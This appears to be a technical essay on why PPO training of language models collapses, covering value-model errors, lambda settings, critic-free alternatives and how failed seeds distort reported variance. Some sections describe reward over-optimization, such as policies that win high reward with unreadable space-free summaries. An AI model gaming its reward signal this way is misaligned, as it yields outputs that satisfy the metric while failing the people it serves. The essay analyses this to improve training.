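Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used PPO and ran most configurations with eight seeds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model took the place of human judges. The KL weight was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 lowered the policy's reward by 0.02 points. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds of retraining, it stayed positive even at high divergence,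 as long as each round started again from the fine-tuned model. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds together did best, which is consistent with the simulations by Gauthier and colleagues. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

The choice of starting policy mattered as much as the data. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, the policy over-optimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When Wolf and colleagues instead started from a blend of earlier and later policies, the average gold score across seeds improved from round to round, but the seeds that had over-optimized most strongly did not recover.

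## Sudden collapse and the value model: more than 20 PPO runs

The Fudan policy collapsed while its reward was still rising. PPO can also fail with a sudden drop in the reward itself. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes such failures in an appendix. The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities, such as translation and reading comprehension, that often accompanies RLHF. The team used a simpler training method for most of the study and PPO as a further check. PPO needed so much tuning that they recorded what had and hadn't worked.

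The policy was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on chatbot conversations, then for one pass on the preferred answers in Anthropic's comparisons, to give PPO a steadier start. They ran PPO with a KL penalty in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face, and tried a grid of learning rates, KL weights, batch sizes and numbers of passes over each batch. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between reward and stability, and two passes over each batch worked best.

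They settled on batches of 512 answers because both 128 and 2,048 made training unstable. The instability at 2,048 is surprising, since larger batches reduce gradient noise. It possibly arose because the policy took more steps on each batch. In the final settings, each step used 32 answers to update the models, so two passes over 512 answers took 32 steps. At 32 answers per step, two passes over 2,048 answers would take 128 steps, and the policy could move much further from the version that wrote the answers.

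Between KL weights of 0.05 and 0.3, a smaller weight gave a higher final reward, as expected from the RLHF objective. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before it reached the highest possible reward, and the resulting model was worse than one trained at 0.05. Lin and colleagues observed this across more than 20 independent runs. The runs did not all use the same settings, and the appendix doesn't give the number of runs at each weight or the number that collapsed, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The reward level was unstable even with the final settings, so the team trained with three seeds and kept the best model, which hides the variation between seeds.

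When a policy collapsed, it suddenly began refusing to answer prompts or replying with unfinished sentences. The average answer became shorter, the reward dropped sharply, and the run failed. These signs are much easier to notice than those of the Fudan collapse.

### How one wrong prediction could spread

Lin and colleagues examined the records of several runs and found that the value model's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time, so they suspected the value model.

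The table shows an example with a three-token answer, a final reward of 1, no KL penalty and $\lambda = 0.95$. It compares accurate predictions with a set in which the value model's prediction before the second token is 1 too high.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Resulting advantage | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Prediction with one error | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
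| Resulting advantage | 0.52 | −0.61 | 0.20 |

The second token was a good choice because it raised the expected reward from 0.6 to 0.8. With the error, the expected reward seems to fall from 1.6 to 0.8, so the advantage becomes negative and PPO makes the token less likely.

The error lowers the advantage of every possible second token by the same amount. These changes cancel on average, so they would do little harm if many answers in the batch had the same first token. But two long answers rarely share more than their first few words, so most positions occur only once in a batch and nothing cancels the error there. The error also raises the first token's advantage by $1-\lambda$ times its size, or 0.05. This increase doesn't cancel even on average, because it rewards any token that leads to the overestimated position.

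The value model trains on the same batch. Its target for the position before the second token is its old prediction plus the advantage, 1.6 − 0.61 = 0.99, so training pulls the prediction back toward the actual reward. But the policy has changed too, and its next answers may contain text that the value model has not trained on, with different rewards. If new errors appear faster than training removes old ones, the advantages get worse with each batch and push the policy further from familiar text. A small KL weight pulls the policy back only weakly, which would fit the collapses below 0.05.

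### Did the value model cause the collapse?

A jump in the value model's loss could also be a result of the collapse. Suppose the policy starts writing unfinished sentences for some other reason, and the reward falls from 2 to −1 while the value model still predicts 2. The squared error jumps from 0 to 9, although the value model was accurate until then. A jump before the collapse is better evidence that the value model caused it than a jump at the same time, and Lin and colleagues saw both.

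They tried a higher learning rate for the value model, a lower one, and one that changed every ten batches. None clearly improved stability or the final reward. The higher rate should have helped if the value model was simply learning too slowly, and the lower one if it was overreacting to noise. The results don't rule out errors that come from the training targets, which a different learning rate wouldn't correct.

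The next attempt used a method from the training of Google's PaLM, whose developers returned to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss spiked. Lin and colleagues saved the policy at every iteration. After a collapse, they went back three iterations, started a new value model, trained it for one iteration with the policy frozen, and then continued PPO. The policy reached a much higher reward than before, but training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations.

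The restart shows that the policy was still usable three iterations before the collapse. It is weaker evidence that the value model caused the collapse, because the restart also gave the policy new answers to learn from. The team doesn't report a restart that kept the old value model. If such a run had collapsed at once, the evidence would be much stronger. The second collapse suggests that a new value model soon develops the same problem, or that the policy had reached a region where PPO is unstable for other reasons. The reward here is the reward model's score, so some of the improvement may be over-optimization.

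### Value errors in long reasoning

Later work on mathematics gives a clearer test because it removes the learned reward model. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and the team used no KL penalty. Ordinary PPO still failed. Answers became much shorter as soon as training started, and accuracy fell with them.

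Yuan and colleagues traced the early failure to the common practice of initializing the value model from a reward model. Reward models tend to give lower scores to less complete text, so the value model starts out predicting a higher reward as the answer gets longer, even if the answer is no more likely to be correct. This rise inflates the advantage estimates. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token over a long stretch, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ the advantages of the tokens in it are too high by about 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2. The team measured the largest bias near the start of answers. They concluded that the updates favored early tokens over later ones, so the policy learned to write shorter answers.

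They first tried training the value model on answers from a frozen policy until its predictions converged, before starting PPO. The Fudan team had also pretrained its value model, but Yuan and colleagues argue that a brief warm-up is not enough. The value model's loss fell quickly at first, which they attribute to its predictions reaching the right range, and then slowly as it learned which tokens improve an answer's chances. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspected that the value model had overfitted in the longest pretraining run. After pretraining, the early collapse in length no longer occurred.

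The other problem was that the final reward hardly reached the early tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the last prediction error has a weight of about 0.006 for a token 100 positions earlier and less than $10^{-11}$ for one 500 positions earlier. The value model's training targets use the same weights, so early in a long answer it learns almost entirely from its own later predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets, which makes each target the actual final reward, and kept $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages. They call this decoupled generalized advantage estimation (decoupled GAE) and the whole method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

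With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of the AIME problems, VC-PPO 41.9%, and GRPO, which has no value model, 35.8%. At about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. VC-PPO without decoupling scored 29.4% at the shorter limit, but this figure probably provides little evidence about the fading reward. The results without decoupling on AIME and a science benchmark match those of a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both models, so the team seems to have raised the policy's $\lambda$ instead of lowering the value model's.

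*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested the two fixes again as part of a larger recipe. Ordinary PPO scored 5 on the 2024 AIME, and the full recipe scored 60. The table gives the score after removing one change at a time.

| Change removed | Purpose of the change | AIME score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value-model pretraining | Corrects the value model before the policy starts to change | 11 |
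| Separate λ for the value model | Trains it on the actual final reward | 33 |
| Length-adaptive λ | Raises the policy's λ for longer answers | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token | Stops tokens in long answers from counting less | 53 |
| Imitation loss | Adds supervised training on correct answers | 54 |
| Group sampling | Samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, not one to each of 8,192 | 55 |

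The two largest drops came from removing the changes to the value model, and when the value model wasn't pretrained, the policy collapsed as in ordinary PPO. The drops can't be read as shares of the improvement, because they add up to 123 points and the total gain was 55. The changes must therefore depend on one another. The smaller drops are uncertain because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

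The length-adaptive rule sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for an answer of $l$ tokens. This gives 0.95 for 400 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. Each advantage then depends mainly on the next 5% of the answer, whatever its length. The final reward still has almost no direct effect on the first tokens, so the value model has to judge them accurately.

Three runs of the full recipe all peaked at 60 or 61, and the ByteDance team saw no crashes. This is better evidence than a single run, but a recipe that failed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. Peak scores also don't show how the runs ended.

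### Changing only what the value model learns from

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested the value model's role more directly in *EasyPPO*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on programming problems, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Generation stops when an answer reaches that limit, so the reward reflects an unfinished attempt. Some developers discard these answers because their rewards are noisy.

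When Zhou and colleagues kept cut-off answers in the training data for both the policy and the value model, the reward collapsed repeatedly. When they discarded these answers for both, finished answers improved, but nearly all answers eventually ran into the length limit and the overall reward stayed low. Training was most stable when they discarded cut-off answers for the policy but kept them for the value model. The last two versions differed only in the value model's training data, so comparing them gives much clearer evidence of the value model's role than the restart experiment does.

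The effect occurs because a value model trained only on finished answers gives the policy no incentive to finish. Suppose half of all answers finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest score 0. A value model trained on all of them predicts 0.3, so an average finished answer has an advantage of 0.3 and PPO makes finishing more likely. A value model trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, so the same answer has an advantage of 0.

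Some instability remained, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to prompts with highly variable rewards. For a given prompt, the expected squared size of the value model's gradient is proportional to

$$\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R\mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R\mid s)$$

where $R$ is the final reward. Suppose the prediction is off by 0.1 on two prompts, and the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 on one and 1 on the other. The sums are 0.02 and 1.01, so the noisier prompt contributes about fifty times as much although the value model has no more to learn from it. EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by its estimated standard deviation, which reduces the ratio to about one half in this example. It also trains the value model on smaller groups of answers, so that when gradient clipping scales down an update because of one extreme answer, it affects fewer others.

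EasyPPO stayed stable for 200 to 300 updates on programming, mathematics and search tasks. The methods it was compared with, ordinary PPO, VAPO and another PPO variant, were each unstable on at least one of these tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran VAPO without its imitation loss, but the result still suggests that VAPO's three good runs don't guarantee stability elsewhere. EasyPPO's best checkpoints scored 14.9%, 2.3% and 9.5% higher than PPO's in relative terms, but comparing best checkpoints leaves out most of the damage from a late collapse. The main comparison also used one run per method and task, so a second seed might have changed which methods appeared stable.

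*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability to the update recipe instead of the value model, and reports that it lessens when each policy update is small and has little noise. The two explanations are compatible. If collapse occurs because the policy changes faster than its value model can adapt, either slower policy updates or a better value model should help.

### Should λ be 1?

Ordinary PPO uses one $\lambda$ for both the policy's advantages and the value model's targets, and studies disagree about the best setting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found PPO considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics at $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly as good at $\lambda = 1$. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes stable PPO training of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that these runs used $\lambda = 1$ and that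 another project, Logic-RL, found PPO clearly better than GRPO at the same setting. Open-Reasoner-Zero also initialized the value model's output layer randomly instead of copying it from a reward model, which avoided the biased start that Yuan and colleagues describe.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* and called a $\lambda$ below 1 critical for robustness. Suppose the value model's prediction changes by at most $\epsilon$ from one token to the next. They proved that when $\lambda$ is below 1, these changes contribute at most about $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$ to the average loss, which is $20\epsilon$ at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 1$, the bound is about $\epsilon T/2$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, or $5{,}000\epsilon$ for 10,000 tokens.

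However, this is a worst case, in which the prediction keeps moving in one direction for the whole answer. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage depends on only one prediction, so the advantage's error can't keep growing with the answer's length if the value model's predictions stay within the range of possible rewards.

The experiments behind the recommendation were very small. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with $\lambda = 1$ on four problems that it never solved, so the reward was always −0.5. From about step 100, the return, which is the value model's target, grew exponentially. But at $\lambda = 1$ the return should equal the sum of the rewards, −0.5, whatever the value model predicts. Something outside this formula must have caused the growth, such as per-token penalties or the handling of cut-off answers. On four solvable problems, training with $\lambda = 1$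 worked, but it took many more steps to shorten the answers than a run with $\lambda = 0.95$ on eight problems.

Yuan and colleagues kept the value model at $\lambda = 1$ and varied only the policy's $\lambda$. AIME accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. This suggests why studies that use the same $\lambda$ for both models disagree. Raising it to 1 gives the value model better targets but makes the policy's advantages noisier, and which effect is larger may depend on the task and the length of the answers. More recent work often uses separate values. *TPPO* (2026) holds the value model's $\lambda$ at 1, trains it to track how the expected reward changes within an answer, and reports better results than PPO at every policy $\lambda$ tested.

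### Training without a value model

Developers can also avoid these problems by removing the value model. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that RLHF doesn't need one. PPO uses a value model to reduce noise in the gradient, which is a serious problem when a policy starts from random weights. But a language model in RLHF has already learned to write good text, so few tokens are plausible at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model they examined, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability after the first step, and the top 16 had over 90%. They concluded that the noise is small enough that reducing it isn't worth the bias from a value model's errors.

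In their own PPO runs the reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it made training slightly better if anything. They also argued that, since the reward model scores only finished answers, training can treat a whole answer as one action. This allows the use of REINFORCE, a much older algorithm, with the gradient

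$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, here the average of past rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, $R - b$.

A variant called RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples several answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other answers as each answer's baseline. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the first has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2.67. The two middle answers each have an advantage of 0, and the last has an advantage of −2.67. Because RLOO calculates the baseline directly from these rewards, it has no value model that could fail.

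Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's chat data. GPT-4 judged the answers against the datasets' reference answers. The "plain policy gradient" in the table is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping, and it still has a value model.

| Method | Value model | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, chat (Pythia) | Win rate, chat (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
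| PPO | yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | no | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers | no | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | no | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE did better than PPO in all three settings, but most of the difference came from the changes to $\lambda$ and clipping. Those changes raised the win rate by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Switching to REINFORCE, which removes the value model, then added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. These last gains could be noise, because with 1,000 test prompts the standard error of a difference between two win rates is around two points. The results are better evidence that RLHF can do without a value model than that the value model does harm. Sampling several answers per prompt helped more than removing the value model, adding 6 to 9 points.

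The large gap between PPO and the other methods on Llama may also reflect a failed PPO run. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, and Lin and colleagues reported unusually short answers as one sign of collapse. Ahmadian and colleagues give one result per method and don't report the spread across seeds, so 32% may not be typical of PPO on this task.

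The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that critic-free methods, which have no value model, have since become the default for training language models with reinforcement learning, and that they match or exceed PPO with far fewer computing resources. The main argument for keeping a value model is that an accurate one could locate mistakes in long answers. If a solution of 10,000 tokens fails because of one wrong step, REINFORCE lowers the probability of every token, including those in the correct steps before the mistake. An accurate value model would predict a lower reward from the wrong step onward, so the penalty would fall on that step.

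*VAPO* supports this argument. Its method scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, against 50 for DAPO, which started from the same Qwen model but has no value model. Other changes in VAPO also contributed to the gap, such as the imitation loss, which was worth about six points in VAPO's tests. VC-PPO's ten-point lead over GRPO comes from a closer comparison. But training a good value model is still difficult. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) uses pretraining and $\lambda = 1$ for the value model but finds them insufficient, and proposes a value model that writes out its reasoning before predicting a value.

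These value-based results all come from tasks with long solutions that can be checked automatically, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues studied short answers scored by a learned reward model. A value model could well be worth training for long, checkable solutions but unnecessary for short answers scored this way.

Removing the value model, as GRPO does, doesn't guarantee stable training. GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of its group from the answer's reward. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty affects the policy. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four problems it couldn't solve, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter answers have a smaller KL penalty.

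## Four seeds, one recipe: how collapsed runs widen the spread

Most of the collapses described so far come from single runs or from runs with different settings, so they don't show how often one recipe fails. Huang and colleagues give a better idea of this in their summarization study, because they trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each and published the failed runs along with the successful ones.

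The team wanted to reproduce an earlier OpenAI result, in which larger models trained with PPO wrote better summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI had tuned the settings separately for each stage of training, but the reproduction used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO at all three model sizes. Each PPO run generated a million summaries with a KL weight of 0.05. GPT-3.5 then compared the policy's summaries with ones the posts' authors had written. The two summaries appeared in random order so that any bias towards the first or second position would cancel out.

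Larger policies generally won more often. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy won nearly 80% of comparisons, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Length may explain part of these results, because PPO lengthened the summaries and longer ones won more often, but PPO still beat the fine-tuned models among summaries of similar length. At 1 billion parameters, however, two of the four runs produced policies that won fewer than 20% of comparisons.

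### High reward, unreadable summaries

The two failed policies had KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from their reference models. Even after the KL penalty, they earned higher RLHF reward than the other runs of that size, so training had succeeded in optimizing its objective.

At a weight of 0.05, the penalties came to about 2.5 and 4.25 points, so the reward model must have scored these summaries very highly. A healthy run with a divergence of 10, for example, would have a penalty of 0.5. To earn a higher reward than that run, the policy with a divergence of 85 would have needed a score at least 3.75 points higher, which is more than twice the standard deviation of the 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores (1.66).

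The divergences are also large for such short texts. A summary has at most 53 tokens, so a total divergence of 85 is at least 1.6 per token. On a geometric average, the policy assigned each token it chose about five times the probability that the reference model did.

The failed policies had learned to leave out spaces. One summary begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continues that way. The words still fit the post, but the text is barely readable. Tokenizers of this kind usually have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the word alone, so the policy only had to switch to the second. Huang and colleagues don't explain why the reward model scored this text highly. The human comparisons probably included very few summaries without spaces, so the reward model may never have learned to give them low scores. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding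 that over-optimization comes mainly from answers unlike the reward model's training data.

Anyone reading a few samples would notice this failure at once, but it would not show in the reward curve. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, says the RLHF reward should keep going up if training is working. By that test, the two failed runs looked better than the healthy ones. KL divergence is a more useful warning here, but no single limit works everywhere, since Anthropic's policies often moved far from their starting point without this kind of damage.

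The same documentation reports a successful run with a policy of the same size, 1 billion parameters. It used a fine-tuned model and a reward model that Huang and colleagues had released, with the same learning rate and number of summaries. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the PPO policy won 64.7% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model 33.0%.

The KL weight of 0.05 had kept the Fudan policy stable, and Lin and colleagues saw collapses only at lower weights. The difference may be that the Fudan recipe capped its rewards. Huang and colleagues normalized theirs by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, but they describe no cap, so a large enough score could outweigh the KL penalty.

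### Tracing the spread upstream

Huang and colleagues repeated every stage of training for each seed, so changing the seed changed much more than PPO's random choices. Two PPO runs of the same size had different starting policies, reference models, reward models and value models, and any of these could have determined whether a run succeeded or collapsed.

At 1 billion parameters, the reward models matched human preferences on 62.8% of validation pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points across the four seeds. Such small differences in overall accuracy are unlikely to explain why some policies collapsed and others did not. Accuracy varied far more with the data than with the seed, from 50.8% (about chance) on one batch of human comparisons to 77.1% on another.

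The average score varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points at 1 billion parameters and 2.39 at 2.8 billion. Most of this variation is probably harmless, since it may only reflect constant offsets between the reward models.

The scale of the scores matters more, because doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving the KL weight. But scale doesn't seem to explain the failures either. The spread of a reward model's scores differed between seeds by about 5% at 1 billion parameters and by 15% at 2.8 billion, yet the team reports over-optimization only in the smaller models.

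The value models started as copies of the reward models, which almost always gave unfinished summaries negative scores. Yuan and colleagues linked a similar bias to collapse in long reasoning. In these runs the bias was present at all three sizes, so it can't by itself explain why only the smallest policies failed.

Agreement with GPT-3.5 differed much more between model sizes. The reward models' preferences matched GPT-3.5's 76.7% of the time at 6.9 billion parameters, 72.6% at 2.8 billion, and only about 40% at 1 billion. This low agreement may be part of the reason the failures occurred at the smallest size, because a reward model whose preferences differ from the judge's more often than not is a poor guide to winning comparisons. It doesn't explain why only two of the four runs failed, because the 40% is an average that the team doesn't break down by seed. Low agreement doesn't guarantee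 failure either, since the successful run in Hugging Face's documentation used a reward model from the same project and nearly doubled the win rate.

Accuracy on unfamiliar text is a better clue. The team also tested the reward models on summaries of news articles, which were not in their training data.

| Reward model size | Accuracy on Reddit summaries | Accuracy on news summaries |
|---|---|---|
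| 1 billion | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 62.7% ± 1.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 66.5% ± 1.0 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 68.6% ± 0.3 |

The ranges are standard deviations across seeds. At 1 billion parameters, the spread was more than six times as large on news as on Reddit posts, although the average accuracy was almost the same. At 6.9 billion, the spread did not increase in this way. PPO moves a policy toward text outside its reward model's training data, so reward models that differ mainly on unfamiliar text could make some runs collapse but not others. These standard deviations are rough because they come from only four seeds. News articles are also much more ordinary than text without spaces.

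In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied the same effect with many more reward models. For the Reddit task, they pretrained five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. Among reward models of the same size, the standard deviation in accuracy was at most 0.8 points. But when two with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to different summaries more than half the time.

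PPO increased this disagreement. During training, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per post from the policy and had pairs of reward models rank them. The two rankings became less similar as training continued, especially with a weak KL penalty. The policy was adapting to the particular reward model that trained it, even where that model's scores differed from those of other reward models. Reward models built from the same pretrained model disagreed less. In the Pythia study, all reward models of the same size shared a pretrained model, so the effect there may have been smaller.

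Other studies also suggest that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how the policy will turn out. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and found that reward models of similar accuracy led to different policies. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy within a fixed amount of training when it gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's answers, because PPO then has little to learn from.

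In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten reward models trained under identical conditions gave different estimates of how much better one answer was than another. On chat prompts, the variance of this score difference averaged 2.37, which is a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance was only 0.09. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores wouldn't change these figures.

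The collapses could still have come from PPO's own randomness. Suppose the starting policy writes one summary in a million without spaces. A run that samples a million summaries would then have a 37% chance of never producing one, and PPO can't reinforce text that the policy never writes. In the other runs, a single high score could make such summaries more common and start the feedback loop, so even two runs with the same reward model could end very differently.

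Repeating only the last stage would help separate these explanations. Suppose PPO ran four more times with the fine-tuned model and reward model from a failed seed. If every run collapsed, the earlier stages would be the likely cause. If only some collapsed, PPO's randomness would be enough to decide the outcome. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains AI agents to do machine-learning work, repeats only the reinforcement learning stage. Every run starts from the same fine-tuned model, and the seed changes the order of the tasks and the sampling of answers. With rewards based only on outcomes, the three runs succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of familiar kinds of tasks. This spread excludes any variation that repeating the fine-tuning would add.

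### The variance of a mixture

Whatever causes the collapses, they have a large effect on the standard deviation. Let $p$ be the probability that a run collapses. Healthy runs have mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and collapsed runs have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The mean of all runs is

$$\mu = (1-p)\,\mu_h + p\,\mu_c$$

This lies $p(\mu_h-\mu_c)$ below the healthy mean and $(1-p)(\mu_h-\mu_c)$ above the collapsed mean. The variance is the expected squared distance from $\mu$. For a healthy run that distance is $\sigma_h^2 + p^2(\mu_h-\mu_c)^2$, and for a collapsed run it is $\sigma_c^2 + (1-p)^2(\mu_h-\mu_c)^2$. Weighting each by its probability, and using $(1-p)p^2 + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$, gives

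$$\sigma^2 = (1-p)\,\sigma_h^2 + p\,\sigma_c^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_h-\mu_c)^2$$

The first two terms are the ordinary variation within each group. The last comes from the gap between the groups.

For example, suppose that a quarter of runs collapse. Healthy runs win 60% of comparisons on average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and collapsed runs win 30% with a standard deviation of 5. The overall mean is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5. The variance is

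$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 25 + 0.1875 \times 900 = 0.75 + 6.25 + 168.75 = 175.75$$

and the standard deviation is about 13.3. The gap term accounts for 96% of the variance.

A standard deviation of 1 for healthy runs is realistic, at least for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write code, reports standard deviations across three seeds of about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and no more than about 0.5 at 32 billion. In the example, though, this number hardly affects the overall standard deviation, which would still be 13.2 if all the healthy runs had the same result. Lowering the collapse rate from 25% to 12.5% would reduce the overall standard deviation to 10.1.

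The table shows how the mean and standard deviation change with the collapse rate when everything else in the example stays the same.

| Collapse rate | Mean win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| 25% | 52.5 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 15.4 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 13.7 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 5.0 |

The gap term is largest when half the runs collapse and is zero when none or all of them do. A recipe that always fails therefore has a smaller standard deviation than one that fails a tenth of the time. A small spread shows that the runs had similar results, which may all be bad.

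Two of the four 1-billion-parameter summarization runs failed, and a failure rate of one half widens the spread most. If the other two policies won about 65% of comparisons, as the policy in Hugging Face's documentation did, they were at least 45 points ahead of the failed ones. This gap alone would give a standard deviation of at least 22.5 points. The 65% comes from a different judge, so this is only a rough estimate.

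The mean can also be misleading in a comparison of two methods. Suppose another method always scores close to 55. That is higher than PPO's mean of 52.5 in the example, but about 5 points lower than a healthy PPO run. A developer who can do only one run would do better on average with the other method. A developer who can detect a collapse and start again would need 1.33 PPO runs on average to get a healthy one, and might prefer PPO.

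### What a study with three runs would report

Researchers who train language models with PPO rarely repeat a run more than a few times. If each run in the example has an independent 25% chance of collapse, the chance that three runs all stay healthy is 0.75³, or 42%. The next table lists the possible outcomes, assuming for simplicity that every healthy run has a win rate of 60% and every collapsed run has a win rate of 30%.

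| Collapsed runs out of three | Chance | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 42% | 50 | 17 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 14% | 40 | 17 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 2% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Two teams could each run the same recipe three times with equal care and report results as different as 60 ± 1 and 50 ± 17, once ordinary variation between healthy runs is included. The first team would have good reason to call PPO stable, and the second to call it unreliable. Neither would likely report a standard deviation near the true value of 13.3, because three runs usually give either a very small spread or one of about 17.

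The mean and standard deviation would describe the results badly even if there were enough runs to estimate them accurately. A reader who sees 52.5 ± 13.3 will probably picture most runs near 52, with a few much better or worse, but in the example hardly any run scores between 42 and 57. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would also put about one run in six above 65.8, whereas in the example none would score that high, because 65.8 is almost six of the healthy runs' standard deviations above their mean.

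### Keeping only the best seed

Some teams train several models and report the best, as Lin and colleagues did with their three PPO seeds. In the example, at least one of three runs is healthy 98.4% of the time, so the best run almost always scores about 60. Even if half of all runs collapsed, the best of three would be healthy 87.5% of the time.

Collapsed runs therefore have very little effect on the best score. Compared with a recipe that never collapses, a 25% collapse rate lowers the expected mean by 7.5 points but the expected best of three by only about 0.7. Comparing PPO's best run with another method's only run also favors PPO, because the best of several healthy runs is slightly better than a typical one.

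Training several models and using the best is still a sensible way to produce a good model, as long as the developers can reliably tell which is best. Comparisons with other methods should count the compute used by all the runs, and the final test should use different prompts from the ones used to choose the model. Reward would have been a bad way to choose among the four 1-billion-parameter summarization policies, because the one with the highest reward had collapsed.

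Researchers can make the same kind of selection when they choose which experiments to publish. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failures in reinforcement learning for language models, describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked." If that is right, collapse is more common in practice than in papers.

### Individual results, the median and a failure count

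The result of every run is the most useful thing a study can report. Three or four numbers take up little more room than a mean and a standard deviation, and readers can see immediately from a list like "60, 61, 59, 30" that one run failed. They can also calculate any other statistic from the list.

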